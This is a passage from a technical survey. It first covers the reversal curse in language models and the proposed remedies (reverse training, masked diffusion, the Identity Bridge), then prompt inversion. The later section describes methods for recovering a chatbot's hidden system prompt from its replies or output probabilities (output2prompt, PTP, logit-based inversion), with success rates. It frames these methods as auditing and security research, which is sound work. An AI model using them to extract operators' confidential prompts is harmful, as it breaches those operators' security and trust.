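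Models trained on 2,000 graphs did well on the question about the son, but almost always failed when given a fact about two new people in the prompt and asked for its inverse. Their accuracy on the first question therefore does not prove that they learned the relation, because they may have just recalled whichever name followed A. With more training graphs, the models learned to apply the rule to new names but recalled fewer of the individual facts.

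A comparison with symmetric relations is more convincing. If A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A, so the model needs no second word for the inverse. The models still did much worse on reversed questions about friends, with results about as bad as for reversed questions about fathers and sons. A failure to understand inverse relations cannot explain the poor results on friends.

For facts about jobs, the training text used both orders ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"), and the gap almost vanished. Zhu, Liu and colleagues attribute reversal failures to an order bias in generating text from left to right. Their result for jobs suggests a slight correction. Those models also generated text from left to right, so the failure seems to depend on which orders the training text contained. They used small models and text built from templates, and did not test the effect of order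 in models already trained on ordinary text.

### Entities, names and recall

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that the main cause is how transformers represent the things that facts are about. They think a model represents Tom Smith one way when it reads his name and another way when it has to predict his name, and does not connect the two. They also think that learning a fact about one person disturbs the representations of people with similar names.

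To test this, they gave every person a single vector in place of a name. The training data contained many facts in both orders and others in only one. Standard transformers learned to reverse the one-order facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. (This score is 1 if the right answer always comes first in the model's ranking and 0.5 if it always comes second.) When the team replaced the vectors with two-token names, in which different people could share a token, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

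This is strong evidence that names matter, and it limits what we can conclude from the theorem of Zhu, Huang and colleagues. Their models also had a single token for each entity and saw many facts in both orders, but never learned to reverse the rest. One likely reason is that in the theorem every pair of tokens has its own weight, so what the model learns about one pair doesn't carry over to another. Wang and Sun also used at least 2,500 entities and three million training steps, whereas the 24-layer experiment used 200 pairs.

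The two explanations are compatible. Training on one order does not directly teach the other, and poorly connected representations may prevent the model from inferring it from a general rule. Ma and colleagues found a similar effect of names. With their added sentences, the model reversed nearly all facts about people with one-token names, but only 10% of facts about people with three-token names. Wang and Sun call their explanation a conjecture, and their solutions depend on knowing in advance where the model represents each entity.

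Other researchers emphasise recall. According to Zhu, Liu and colleagues, *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) attributes the curse to a bias in how models retrieve facts. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes two models that were trained identically on a set of facts but had different earlier practice in answering questions. Both recalled the facts more than 99% of the time in the wording they had trained on, but their accuracy differed sharply when the questions took other forms. The reversal curse could be an extreme case of this, in which the model has stored the fact but does not retrieve it when asked the question in reverse.

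*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) treats facts as paths through a network. Training shortens these paths into direct links in the direction the text supports, so the reverse link stays weak and needs much more training to appear. This explanation is largely the same as the one based on the loss. But in the one-layer proof by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, more training on the same data never helps the reverse direction.

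### Why the curse is not the arrow of time

The arrow of time is a gap in average loss between a model trained and tested on forward text and one trained and tested on backward text. The reversal curse is a single model's failure to recall a particular fact in an order it never trained on. The effects also differ greatly in size. The gap in loss for English was 0.76% in the original experiment, while reversing the question cut GPT-3's accuracy from 96.7% to 0.1%.

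A simple dataset can produce the curse without any arrow of time. Suppose it contains 30 equally likely sentences like the one about Daphne Barrington, each with a different name followed by a different description. A perfect forward model has a loss of ln 30, or 3.40 nats, on the name and zero on the description. A perfect backward model has a loss of 3.40 nats on the description and zero on the name. The totals are equal, so there is no arrow of time, but the forward model was never trained to produce a name from a description.

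A model with a perfect training loss can still have the reversal curse, because the loss only measures predictions on text that occurs in the training data. If the film's title never comes before the director's name in that data, the model's predictions for that order can be completely wrong without raising its loss.

A backward model should have the opposite problem. It reads the sentence about Daphne Barrington from the end, so it learns to predict her name from the film. It should be able to name the director of *A Journey Through Time*, but not the film that Daphne Barrington directed. Since each model has trouble with the order it did not train on, the curse gives no reason to expect a higher loss from the backward model.

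The arrow of time does not explain the curse either. In the experiment with prime numbers, the backward model trained directly on finding factors from their products and still did badly, because factoring is hard to learn. Naming a film's director requires no such calculation. In the knowledge-graph experiment, models had little trouble with either order once the training text included both.

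## Does training on reversed text remove the reversal curse?

A forward model trained on "A is B" never has to predict A from B, so an obvious remedy is to also train it on a reversed copy of every text. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, a 2024 paper from Meta, tested this by training one model on half ordinary and half reversed sequences, so that it learns to predict in both directions. The researchers compare the reversed copies to a second language, which the model can recognise by its strange syntax.

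### Four ways to reverse a sentence

The table shows the paper's four methods applied to a shortened version of the paper's example, assuming the tokenizer splits "Pfeiffer" into "Pf" and "eiffer".

| Method | Training text |
|---|---|
| None | Tom Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer. |
| Reverse the tokens | . eiffer Pf Lee Mary to born was Cruise Tom |
| Reverse the words | . Pfeiffer Lee Mary to born was Cruise Tom |
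| Reverse the words but keep names intact | . Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Tom Cruise |
| Reverse random segments | Mary Lee Pfeiffer. / born to / Tom Cruise was |

To keep names intact, the researchers first run software that recognises them. For random segments, a program cuts the text into pieces of up to k tokens, reverses their order and puts a special token (shown here as a slash) between them. It makes new cuts each time the model trains on the text.

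In every reversed version, the model has to predict Tom Cruise's name after reading his mother's. But only the last two methods can present both names in the form a question would use.

The simplest test used artificial facts such as "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42". Training included every pair in this order and half of the pairs in the opposite order. The table shows how often the models could reverse the other half.

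| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward text only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus reversed words | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Plus reversed words, names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plus random segments of up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Plus random segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Word reversal teaches the model the link it needs, but with the words in each name in reverse order. To answer a normal question, the model must also connect "b42 b54" with "b54 b42", which gets harder as names get longer. Random-segment reversal avoids this problem if the segments are long enough to hold a whole name.

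The team found the same pattern with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of invented people. When asked for a person's full name from six details, models trained with intact names answered 99.0% correctly, and models trained on random segments 99.8%. Models trained with token or word reversal scored zero. But when asked for only the last name, models trained with word reversal scored 99.3%, and those trained with intact names scored 0.3%. Word-reversed text puts the last name first, so the model can produce it straight from the details. A model trained on intact names seems to need to produce the first name before it can recall the last.

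No method could recover a name from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together.

The team also fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on fictitious celebrities like those of Berglund and colleagues. After training on names followed by descriptions, the model had to name the person described. It scored 0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 89.7% when reversal kept names intact, and 99.0% when reversal kept random segments intact. After training on descriptions followed by names, it had to produce the description, and the scores were 4%, 6% and 70%. The name-recognition software does not protect long phrases such as descriptions, so the method that keeps names intact still scrambles them. Reversal therefore has to leave intact whatever the question asks for.

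### Real facts and ordinary performance

Training a model from scratch on web text is a harder test. The team trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of forward text, and others on 1 trillion tokens in both directions, which takes the same amount of computing. They then asked each model to name a given parent's famous child, allowing ten attempts. The forward model succeeded for 3.9% of the parents, as did the model trained with token reversal. Random-segment reversal raised this to 6.6%, and a mixture of 95% word reversal and 5% reversal with intact names raised it to 10.4%. This is an improvement, but even the best model failed for about nine in ten parents. The models were also small and rarely named the correct relative in either direction.

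Reverse training did little harm to ordinary performance. On nine standard benchmarks, the forward model averaged 49.4%, the random-segment model 48.8% and the token-reversal model 48.1%. A forward model trained on the same 1 trillion tokens without reversed copies averaged 47.5%. So adding reversed copies may help slightly when text is scarce, but new forward text is slightly better when computing power is the limit.

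*Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fine-tuning experiment with intact names on four Llama and Qwen models and got much weaker results. Given a description, the models got only 8% to 13% of the words in the name right. On biographies they scored below 3%. This may be partly because Pan's team used one wording of each fact, whereas the dataset of Berglund and colleagues has thirty. The models had also learned the facts less well, but this cannot fully explain the weaker results, because one Qwen model scored 90% in the trained order and only 9% in reverse.

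### Does LEDOM resolve the curse?

Yin and colleagues say that their backward model, LEDOM, naturally resolves the reversal curse. Their evidence is one example from a table of selected outputs. Given the ending "is the author of Harry Potter", LEDOM supplies the beginning, "J.K. Rowling".

But a backward model reads sentences from the end, so LEDOM is only completing this one in the order it trained on. A forward model does the equivalent when it completes "J.K. Rowling is the author of". The example therefore doesn't show that LEDOM can learn a fact in one order and recall it in the other. Harry Potter is also a poor test case, because the book and its author appear in both orders many times on the web.

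A better test would train LEDOM on the invented fact about Daphne Barrington and then ask which film she directed, which should be hard for a backward model. Yin and colleagues report no such test. They attribute LEDOM's low trivia scores partly to the order in which text states facts, which suggests that LEDOM still depends on that order. Their suggestion to combine a forward and a backward model is more promising, because the pair would cover both orders even if each model covered only one.

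### Filling in hidden words

Masked diffusion models don't predict text in a fixed direction. During training, a random share of a text's tokens is hidden, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. The best-known open examples are LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion.

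Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned both, along with three forward models, on facts in one order and tested the models on those facts in the other order. The table shows exact-match accuracy on the reversed questions. The first two columns cover parents and children, and the T-REx column covers many kinds of relation.

| Model | Trained on parent, then child | Trained on child, then parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
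| LLaDA (masked diffusion) | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream (masked diffusion) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (forward) | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (forward) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B (forward) | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The two diffusion models scored between 62% and 92% on these datasets in the trained order, so reversing the question still lowered their accuracy in every case.

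The usual explanation for their advantage is that hiding words trains them in both directions. When "Alice" is hidden in "Alice's child is Bob", the model has to restore her name from Bob's. Jeon and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why the model can then complete "Bob's parent is …", since the clue (Bob) is to the right of the missing name in training but to the left of it in the question.

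Their answer is a theory of a one-layer model. When Alice's name is hidden, the visible word "Bob" adds this amount to the score for "Alice":

α × Y(Alice, Bob)

Y(Alice, Bob) is a number stored in the weights that measures how strongly Bob suggests Alice. The other factor, α, is how much attention the hidden position pays to Bob. Only α depends on word positions, because RoPE, the usual way of encoding position in current models, affects attention but not the information a word passes on. Jeon and colleagues prove that training with Bob on the right raises Y(Alice, Bob) and lowers the corresponding numbers for competing names. The higher Y(Alice, Bob) then also helps the model predict Alice when Bob is on the left. Training a forward model on the same sentence leaves Y(Alice, Bob) unchanged, much as in the one-layer proof by Zhu, Huang and colleagues.

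The hidden position must also keep attending to Bob after the switch. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, but their proof assumes something about the model's internal vectors that they have not established for real models.

One experiment tested the theory on one-layer models. Each training sequence contained a pair such as d and D, always with the lower-case letter first, and filler everywhere else. In ten-token sequences, the diffusion model restored the lower-case letter 99.3% of the time in the trained order and 43.1% in reverse, while a forward model scored 99.8% and 0%. The researchers then changed only how the diffusion model encoded position, which is the part that matters in the theory. Reverse accuracy fell to 11.5% with an encoding that mixes position into the information each token passes on, and rose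 to 99.8% with ALiBi, which adjusts attention scores for distance. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in small models.

### When diffusion models still fail

Masked diffusion does not always prevent the reversal curse. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA on the names of companies and their chief executives, always with the company first. When asked for a company's executive, it answered correctly 84% of the time, and 78% when they reworded the question but kept the order. When they asked for the company given the executive, accuracy was below 0.4%.

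Their other experiment, on parents and children, is harder to interpret. Accuracy was 92% on the trained question and 47% or 25% on reversed ones, depending on the wording. But it was also only 24% on a reworded question in the original order, so much of the loss may not be due to reversal.

The two teams' training methods may explain why their results differ. After training LLaDA on statements with randomly hidden words, He's team trained it for 50 passes on questions and answers in which only the answer was hidden. This second stage trains the model only from question to answer, which could weaken its recall in the other direction, though neither team tested this.

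Long names also cause trouble for LLaDA. About 27% of its errors in the parent–child analysis involved broken names, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". DiffER tries to fix this by hiding whole names at once, showing 200 of the facts in both orders and adding 200 exercises on inverse relations. Scores rose only slightly, from 46.7% to 49.8% on one parent–child question and from 0.3% to 2.9% on companies. The 200 facts shown in both orders make up 12% to 13% of each dataset, so unless the test excluded them, the model could have gained this much just from seeing some of the answers.

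Pan and colleagues adapted the training method of diffusion models to ordinary forward models. Their prompt contains a text with 5% to 95% of its tokens hidden, and the model learns to write out the full text, using the usual next-token loss. Without paraphrases, Llama 3.1's score for producing a name from a description rose from 0% to 95%. The researchers also tested it on 94 Wikipedia articles about recent events, with questions that reversed the order of information in the text, and its score rose from 28% to 93%. The benefit disappeared when they replaced the partly hidden text with random tokens, so the improvement came from restoring the text and not just from the longer prompt.

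### One reversible fact or two?

A model that answers in both directions might store one fact that it can use either way, or two separate links. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for the difference inside BERT-Large, an older model trained to fill in hidden words, and Gemma 3, which they fine-tuned with Pan's method. On the fictitious celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%. On nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", they scored 60.2% and 16.7%. Gemma's results are well below those of Pan's team, perhaps partly because Pan's measure gives credit for individual correct words.

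The researchers then compared the models' internal states just before they answered. If a fact and its reverse shared one representation, their states should be closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts. Across 20 facts, the states for the forward and reverse questions were far apart in both models. To look for a consistent change from a fact to its reverse, the researchers subtracted one state from the other and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from those between other pairs of facts. For Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from changes to an unrelated fact. For BERT, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same thing.

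Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both models store two entries. The comparison of states is only suggestive, because the forward and reverse questions have different answers. A model about to output "Bob" should be in a different state from one about to output "Alice", even if both answers come from a single stored fact. The classifier could also miss a nonlinear connection.

But the theory of masked diffusion supports the same conclusion. The one-layer model uses Y(Bob, Alice) to answer the forward question and Y(Alice, Bob) to answer the reverse one. These are separate numbers, and hiding random words happens to train both from a single sentence. If training never hides A, Y(Alice, Bob) gets no training, which fits the earlier finding that reversal accuracy drops to zero in that case.

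### The Identity Bridge

The Identity Bridge, the remedy of Ma and colleagues, never asks the model to produce Alice from Bob during training. For each couple, the training data contains three statements in question-and-answer form:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The test asks for Bob's wife. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name in the training data, so the model may come to treat them alike and name the same wife for both.

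The one-layer theory gives a more exact reason, again based on how training tends towards a small nuclear norm. In a simplified case with one couple, each trained association has a weight of 1 and the untrained one from Bob to Alice has a weight of x.

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Alice | 1 | x |
| Score for Bob | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the bottom left represents the fact about Alice's husband, and the two 1s on the diagonal come from the identity statements. Filling in the reverse link lowers the nuclear norm from √5 (about 2.24) at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1. Without the identity statements, the diagonal would be zero and the norm would be 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is zero. Ma and colleagues prove that, with several couples, the correct wife gets a higher score than anyone else.

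Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy of about 50% falls short of this, partly because the model tended to copy the name in the question, answering for example that Bob's wife is Bob. When the researchers used the simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts and made this copying error about 60% of the time. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, and ranged from 12% to 55% across the seven values they tried.

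### What the remedies cost and teach

| Remedy | Main cost | How the model gets from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse training | Twice as many tokens, or half as much text for the same compute | Trains on a reversed copy |
| Separate backward model | A second full training run | Reads the original sentence from the end |
| Masked diffusion | Up to 16 times the compute to match a forward model's loss when each text appears once | Restores A when it is hidden |
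| Masked fine-tuning | 2.2 times the compute per step and a third more memory | Restores A when it is hidden |
| Identity Bridge | Eight specially written examples per couple | Infers it from related statements |

Some of these drawbacks are smaller in practice. Masked fine-tuning took only 19% more time per step than ordinary fine-tuning in Pan's experiment, and the team reports that it needed fewer steps. Recognising names takes so much computation that the Meta researchers did it for only 5% of their reversed web text, but splitting text into random segments doesn't require recognising names.

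Wang and Sun object that reversed data and masked training sidestep the problem, because they reduce how much the model has to generalise. They are largely right, since in the first four remedies some model trains directly on predicting A from B for the fact being tested. The model must still generalise somewhat, from scrambled or partly hidden text to a normal question, but it doesn't have to learn that "husband" and "wife" are inverses and apply that rule to a new couple.

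The Identity Bridge comes closer, because Llama had to infer that Alice is Bob's wife. But the extra sentences spell out the connection between "wife" and "husband" for every couple, and the model still gets about half of the answers wrong. Masked fine-tuning is currently more reliable for someone who only needs a model to recall known facts in both orders.

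## How can a prompt be recovered from the output it produced?

Prompt inversion means working backwards from a model's reply to the prompt that produced it. A company might want to know whether outsiders could extract its chatbot's hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, from the chatbot's replies. An auditor might want to find a prompt that makes a model give a particular answer.

An outsider trying to extract a system prompt has to find the actual prompt or something close to it, but an auditor can use any prompt that produces a given answer, even one nobody has ever typed.

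### Why searches return gibberish

Suppose the output is "Paris" and there are two candidate prompts. The model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "What is the capital of France?" and 0.99 after a gibberish string of seven tokens. A program that maximises the likelihood of the output therefore picks the gibberish.

Bayes' rule also accounts for the prior. The GPT-2 model in the original English experiment averaged a loss of 2.88 nats per token, so a typical seven-token text has a total loss of about 20.2 nats. If the gibberish is no more probable than any other seven tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, its loss is 75.8 nats.

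| Prompt | −ln likelihood | −ln prior | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 0.11 | 20.16 | 20.27 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 75.77 | 75.78 |

Including the prior reverses the choice, making the question about 10²⁴ times as probable as the gibberish. The gibberish would be chosen only if its prior were at least 91% of the question's.

No probability can exceed 1, so no prompt can improve on the question's log-likelihood by more than 0.11 nats. But a search based only on likelihood will favor any prompt that scores higher, however small the gain. There are about 8 × 10³² strings of seven tokens, nearly all of them unreadable, and at least one of the unreadable strings very likely makes "Paris" slightly more probable than the best readable question does.

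*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) used likelihood maximisation to find unintelligible replacements for many ordinary prompts. These "evil twins" also work on models other than the one used to find them. According to Nando Tezoh and colleagues, when Melamed's team added a term for fluency, the prompts became readable but did not resemble the original questions. A prior that favours fluent text can therefore make a prompt readable without recovering the original.

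### How BayesPrompt works

BayesPrompt, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues released in August 2026, draws prompts from the posterior. It uses two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, both fine-tuned on NQ-Open's short questions and answers. The forward model learns to answer the questions and supplies the likelihood and the prior. The backward model learns to generate a question from its answer.

Given a target answer, the program works as follows:

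1. The backward model generates a question as a starting point.
2. The program proposes a small edit at a random position. It replaces one or two tokens with probability 0.6, inserts a token with probability 0.2, or deletes one with probability 0.2. New tokens come either from the forward model, which looks at the tokens to the left, or from the backward model, which looks at the answer and the tokens to the right.
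3. The program accepts or rejects the edit, then returns to step 2.
4. After many steps, it keeps the current question as its result.

Step 3 follows the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is too large to calculate in full. The program accepts a change from prompt x to prompt x′ with probability

min(1, [P(x′, y) · Q(x | x′)] / [P(x, y) · Q(x′ | x)])

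P(x, y) is the prior of the prompt x times the likelihood of the answer y given x. Q(x′ | x) is the probability that the program proposes x′ from x. The two Q terms correct for edits that the program proposes more often in one direction than the other. P(y) cancels, so the program never has to calculate it.

Suppose the answer is "Paris", the current prompt is "What is the capital of Spain?", and the forward model proposes replacing "Spain" with "France". The ratio of the forward model's probabilities for these two words appears in the priors and, inverted, in the Q terms, so it cancels. If a question mark is equally likely after either word, only the likelihoods remain. If "Paris" has probability 0.9 after the question about France and 0.001 after the question about Spain, the acceptance ratio is 0.9/0.001 = 900, and the program always accepts the edit. It would accept the opposite edit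 one time in 900. Because it sometimes accepts a worse prompt, it can move on from a prompt that no single edit would improve, and in the long run it visits each prompt in proportion to its posterior probability.

### Fluent prompts and confident answers

The team tested BayesPrompt on 371 question–answer pairs from NQ-Open and compared it with three searches that started from ten random tokens. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to list promising token replacements, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. GCG-Reg adds the prior to the same search. GD-PEZ adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model and repeatedly moves them to the nearest real tokens.

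The researchers measured each prompt's fluency, which is its prior probability, and its confidence, which is the probability of the target answer given the prompt. GCG's prompts had much higher confidence than the real questions, but they were gibberish. One of its prompts for "Sebastian Vettel" starts "Bin whose_copy accused Plantae". BayesPrompt's prompts were the most fluent, with slightly lower confidence than the real questions. For Vettel, it produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century".

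An AI judge chose BayesPrompt's question as the most plausible for 329 of the 371 answers. But many of these readable prompts may not produce the target answer. The paper gives 13 examples from this comparison and lists an answer beside each prompt, apparently the one the model gave. BayesPrompt's answer matches the target in only two of them. For example, the real question "when did texas become a part of the us" has the answer December 29, 1845. BayesPrompt's version, "when did the t book first be around", is listed with the answer "around 1960". The other methods' prompts usually miss the target too.

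This can happen even when confidence is close to that for the real questions, because a model with 1 billion parameters may not have learned many of the answers. The prior also favors prompts with less detail. An average English token lowers the prompt's log prior by 2.88 nats, so adding one improves the posterior only if it makes the answer about 18 times as probable. If the model has only weakly learned when Texas joined the United States, mentioning Texas may not raise the answer's probability that much.

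### How much the backward model helped

GCG-Reg includes the prior and still produced strings such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel", so a missing prior cannot fully explain unreadable prompts. A readable question would have scored better by GCG-Reg's own measure, but the search did not find one from a random start.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues therefore also started the three searches from the backward model's guesses. All three produced more fluent prompts, and GCG-Reg improved the most. Its fluency scores had barely overlapped with those of the real questions when it started from random text. Now they overlapped substantially, although its confidence fell below that of the real questions. GCG-Reg was now broadly comparable to BayesPrompt, which stayed slightly ahead on both fluency and confidence. GCG and GD-PEZ kept about the same confidence as before and were still far less fluent than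 the real questions.

Much of BayesPrompt's advantage therefore seems to come from its starting point. The AI judge compared it only with searches that started from random tokens, so the 329 wins overstate what the sampler itself contributes. The main comparison also leaves out the backward model's unedited guesses, so it doesn't show how much the editing improves them.

The sampler may not move far from the backward model's guesses, since it eventually accepts only about 2% of proposed edits. The researchers conclude that it starts in a good region and explores it well, partly because forward and backward proposals lead to the same average score. But both versions start from the backward model's guesses, and a stuck sampler would also reject nearly all edits. A stronger test would start the sampler from very different prompts and check whether the results agree.

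Zhou and Ou (2026) ran into this problem in *BayesPO*. In a task where the prompt had to complete a poem, their sampler got stuck near a wrong line. They solved this by running several samplers at once, some of which accepted worse prompts more readily, and letting them swap prompts.

Zhou and Ou had already treated the search for a prompt as sampling in work published a month before that of Nando Tezoh's team, which knew of no earlier example. Zhou and Ou look for an instruction that explains several examples, and they don't use a backward model. They used four English sentences with classical Chinese translations, and the best of ten runs from random tokens found a Chinese instruction meaning "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression." So a sampler can find readable prompts without a backward model, at least on an easy task.

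Zhou and Ou's method raised average accuracy on 24 tasks from 60.04% to 63.23%. They also found that on some tasks accuracy fell while the prompt's posterior probability rose, because the prompt fitted the few examples too closely.

### Recovering the actual prompt

BayesPrompt searches for plausible prompts, and the ones it finds often have little in common with the original. Research on recovering the original prompt began with *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which used the probabilities that a target model gives to every possible next token after the prompt. For Llama 2, that is 32,000 probabilities, and even the tiny ones contain information about the prompt.

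Morris and colleagues trained T5, a model with 222 million parameters that turns one sequence into another, to produce the prompt from these numbers. Its training data came from a set of 2.33 million prompts. It exactly recovered 26.6% of new prompts given to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 23.4% of those given to the chat version. A similar model that saw only the text of a reply recovered none exactly.

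The recovered prompts often had the right form but the wrong names. For example, a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* was recovered as one about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

Later methods used more of the reply. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used next-token probabilities from up to 64 steps of the reply, because some parts of a prompt affect only what comes later. This raised exact recovery to 51.1% for Llama 2 Chat. For Llama 3 Instruct, it was 32.6% with 32 steps.

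Many services do not show these probabilities, so other methods use only text. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, built output2prompt, which reconstructs a prompt from about 64 replies to it. It recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly for Llama 2 Chat. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs only five replies. It requires no training because an existing forward model guesses the prompt.

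### Previous-token prediction

Previous-token prediction (PTP), a method that Suhail and colleagues released in July 2026, needs only one reply to reconstruct a prompt. Their main target was the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters. The backward model has the same architecture but was trained from random weights.

To create training data, the researchers gave the target each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary as a first token and let it continue for up to 256 tokens. They reversed these texts and trained the backward model on them. One pass through the vocabulary produces about 38 million tokens and takes about an hour on one graphics processor, and the target generates new text for every pass.

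They then had the target model answer 400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and trained the backward model on the reversed prompt–response pairs.

The table shows how closely the recovered prompts matched the originals for 100 other ShareGPT prompts. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, and cosine similarity compares their meaning.

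| Method | "Exact match" | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 64.8 | 63.1 | 86.1 |
| output2prompt, trained on 30,000 other prompts and 400 from ShareGPT | 25.4 | 40.6 | 89.4 |
| output2prompt, trained on 400 from ShareGPT | 19.9 | 33.5 | 87.0 |
| *Reverse Prompt Engineering* | 0.6 | 2.4 | 65.3 |

PTP is much better at recovering the prompt's wording, while output2prompt is slightly better at recovering its meaning. The comparison may be unfair to output2prompt, which works best with many replies to each prompt. Suhail's team does not say how many replies output2prompt received.

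To test the recovered prompts, the researchers gave them to the target model. The new responses had an average cosine similarity of 88.1 to the original ones, compared with 86.2 for the better version of output2prompt.

### What "near-exact" means

Suhail and colleagues call their reconstruction "near-exact" in the paper's title, and they define an exact match as a prompt with exactly the same tokens as the original. Their numbers do not fit that definition, so PTP's score of 64.8 cannot be taken as the percentage of prompts it recovered perfectly.

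They also report token F1, which measures how many tokens two prompts have in common. A perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so the average token F1 cannot be lower than the percentage of perfect recoveries. But the average is 63.6 and the "exact match" score is 64.77, so that score cannot be the percentage of perfect recoveries. With a single attempt at each of 100 prompts, that percentage would also have to be a whole number. The score probably gives credit for partly correct prompts.

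PTP's 64.8 therefore can't be compared with the 51.1% that Nazir's team reports. Many of PTP's recoveries do seem very close, since the researchers' histograms show a large group of nearly perfect scores and a smaller group of poor ones. Some replies also make the task easier by repeating the prompt. One answer to "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" begins by advising the user to reach out to competitors to gain insights into their pricing strategies.

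The failures can be severe. PTP took a response to a question about whether coordinating prices with competitors is appropriate and produced a question about a product "that is double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". The target's answer to this new question discusses finding more suppliers and managing risk. Suhail and colleagues describe the two answers as closely aligned, but the second does not address price coordination.

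### Generic and fitted backward models

A backward model fitted to a particular target model can learn that model's peculiarities, whereas a generic backward model learns from ordinary text. Suppose the target wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Given that answer, a generic backward model might suggest the prompt "What is the largest city in Australia?" A backward model fitted to the target should also suggest "What is the capital of Australia?"

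BayesPrompt starts with a generic guess because its backward model learns from the answers in NQ-Open. The sampler then adapts the guess to the target model using that model's likelihoods, which requires access to its probabilities. PTP needs only text from the target model and adapts to that model during training.

It is unclear how much the fitting contributes to PTP's results. The backward model failed when Suhail and colleagues trained it on the 400 ShareGPT prompts alone, so it needs the earlier training on generated text. But they did not compare this with training on the same amount of ordinary text, so we can't tell whether the model needs text from this particular target or just more text.

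The experiments on other models suggest that recovering a prompt's exact wording depends more on the target model than recovering its general meaning does. When a Qwen backward model was applied to responses from Llama 2 Chat, the exact match score fell from 65 to 17, while cosine similarity only fell from 86 to 84. Some of the loss is due to the two models' different tokenizers.

The choice of prompts for the final training stage also matters. The model's BLEU score on ShareGPT was 25.8 when this stage used 30,000 prompts from the collection Morris's team had assembled, compared with 63.1 when it used ShareGPT prompts. The researchers say that this stage mainly teaches the model how to format prompts. The drop suggests that it also changes the model's prior, meaning which prompts it expects.

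### When many prompts fit

If two prompts make an output equally probable, only their prior probabilities can distinguish them. This is common with short answers. The answer "1962" fits a question about when the Petrified Forest became a national park and thousands of other questions. Paraphrased prompts cause the same problem with long answers, because a model may give almost the same response to each.

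The ambiguity is worse when prompts can be longer. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) scored every possible prompt up to a maximum length for small models that predict binary sequences. Many prompts were almost as good as the best one, and their number grew with the maximum length.

More replies make it easier to tell which candidate prompt produced them, unless the candidates produce exactly the same distribution of replies. If the actual prompt makes each reply 1.1 times as probable, on average, as another candidate does, then 64 independent replies favour it by a factor of 1.1⁶⁴, or about 450.

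Much of the ambiguity arises because text contains only a small part of what the model computed. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts lead to different internal states in transformer language models. They found no two prompts with the same state in billions of tests on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from these states. But an output token shows only which token the model chose, and many different states lead to the same choice.

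*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by searching for random prompts of up to three tokens in a model with 33 million parameters, with full access to its weights. In some tests, the search could also use the model's logits, the scores it turns into probabilities.

| What the search could see | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Text of 1 output token | 0.7% |
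| Text of 25 output tokens | 14.8% |
| Text of 100 output tokens | 16.7% |
| Text of 100 output tokens, with the top logit for each | 69.0% |
| All 50,257 logits for 1 output token | 99.9% |

Lengthening the output text from 25 to 100 tokens barely helped recover the prompt, but adding one number per token helped a lot. The text of one reply was rarely enough to identify even a three-token prompt. These prompts were random, however, and natural ones are easier to recover.

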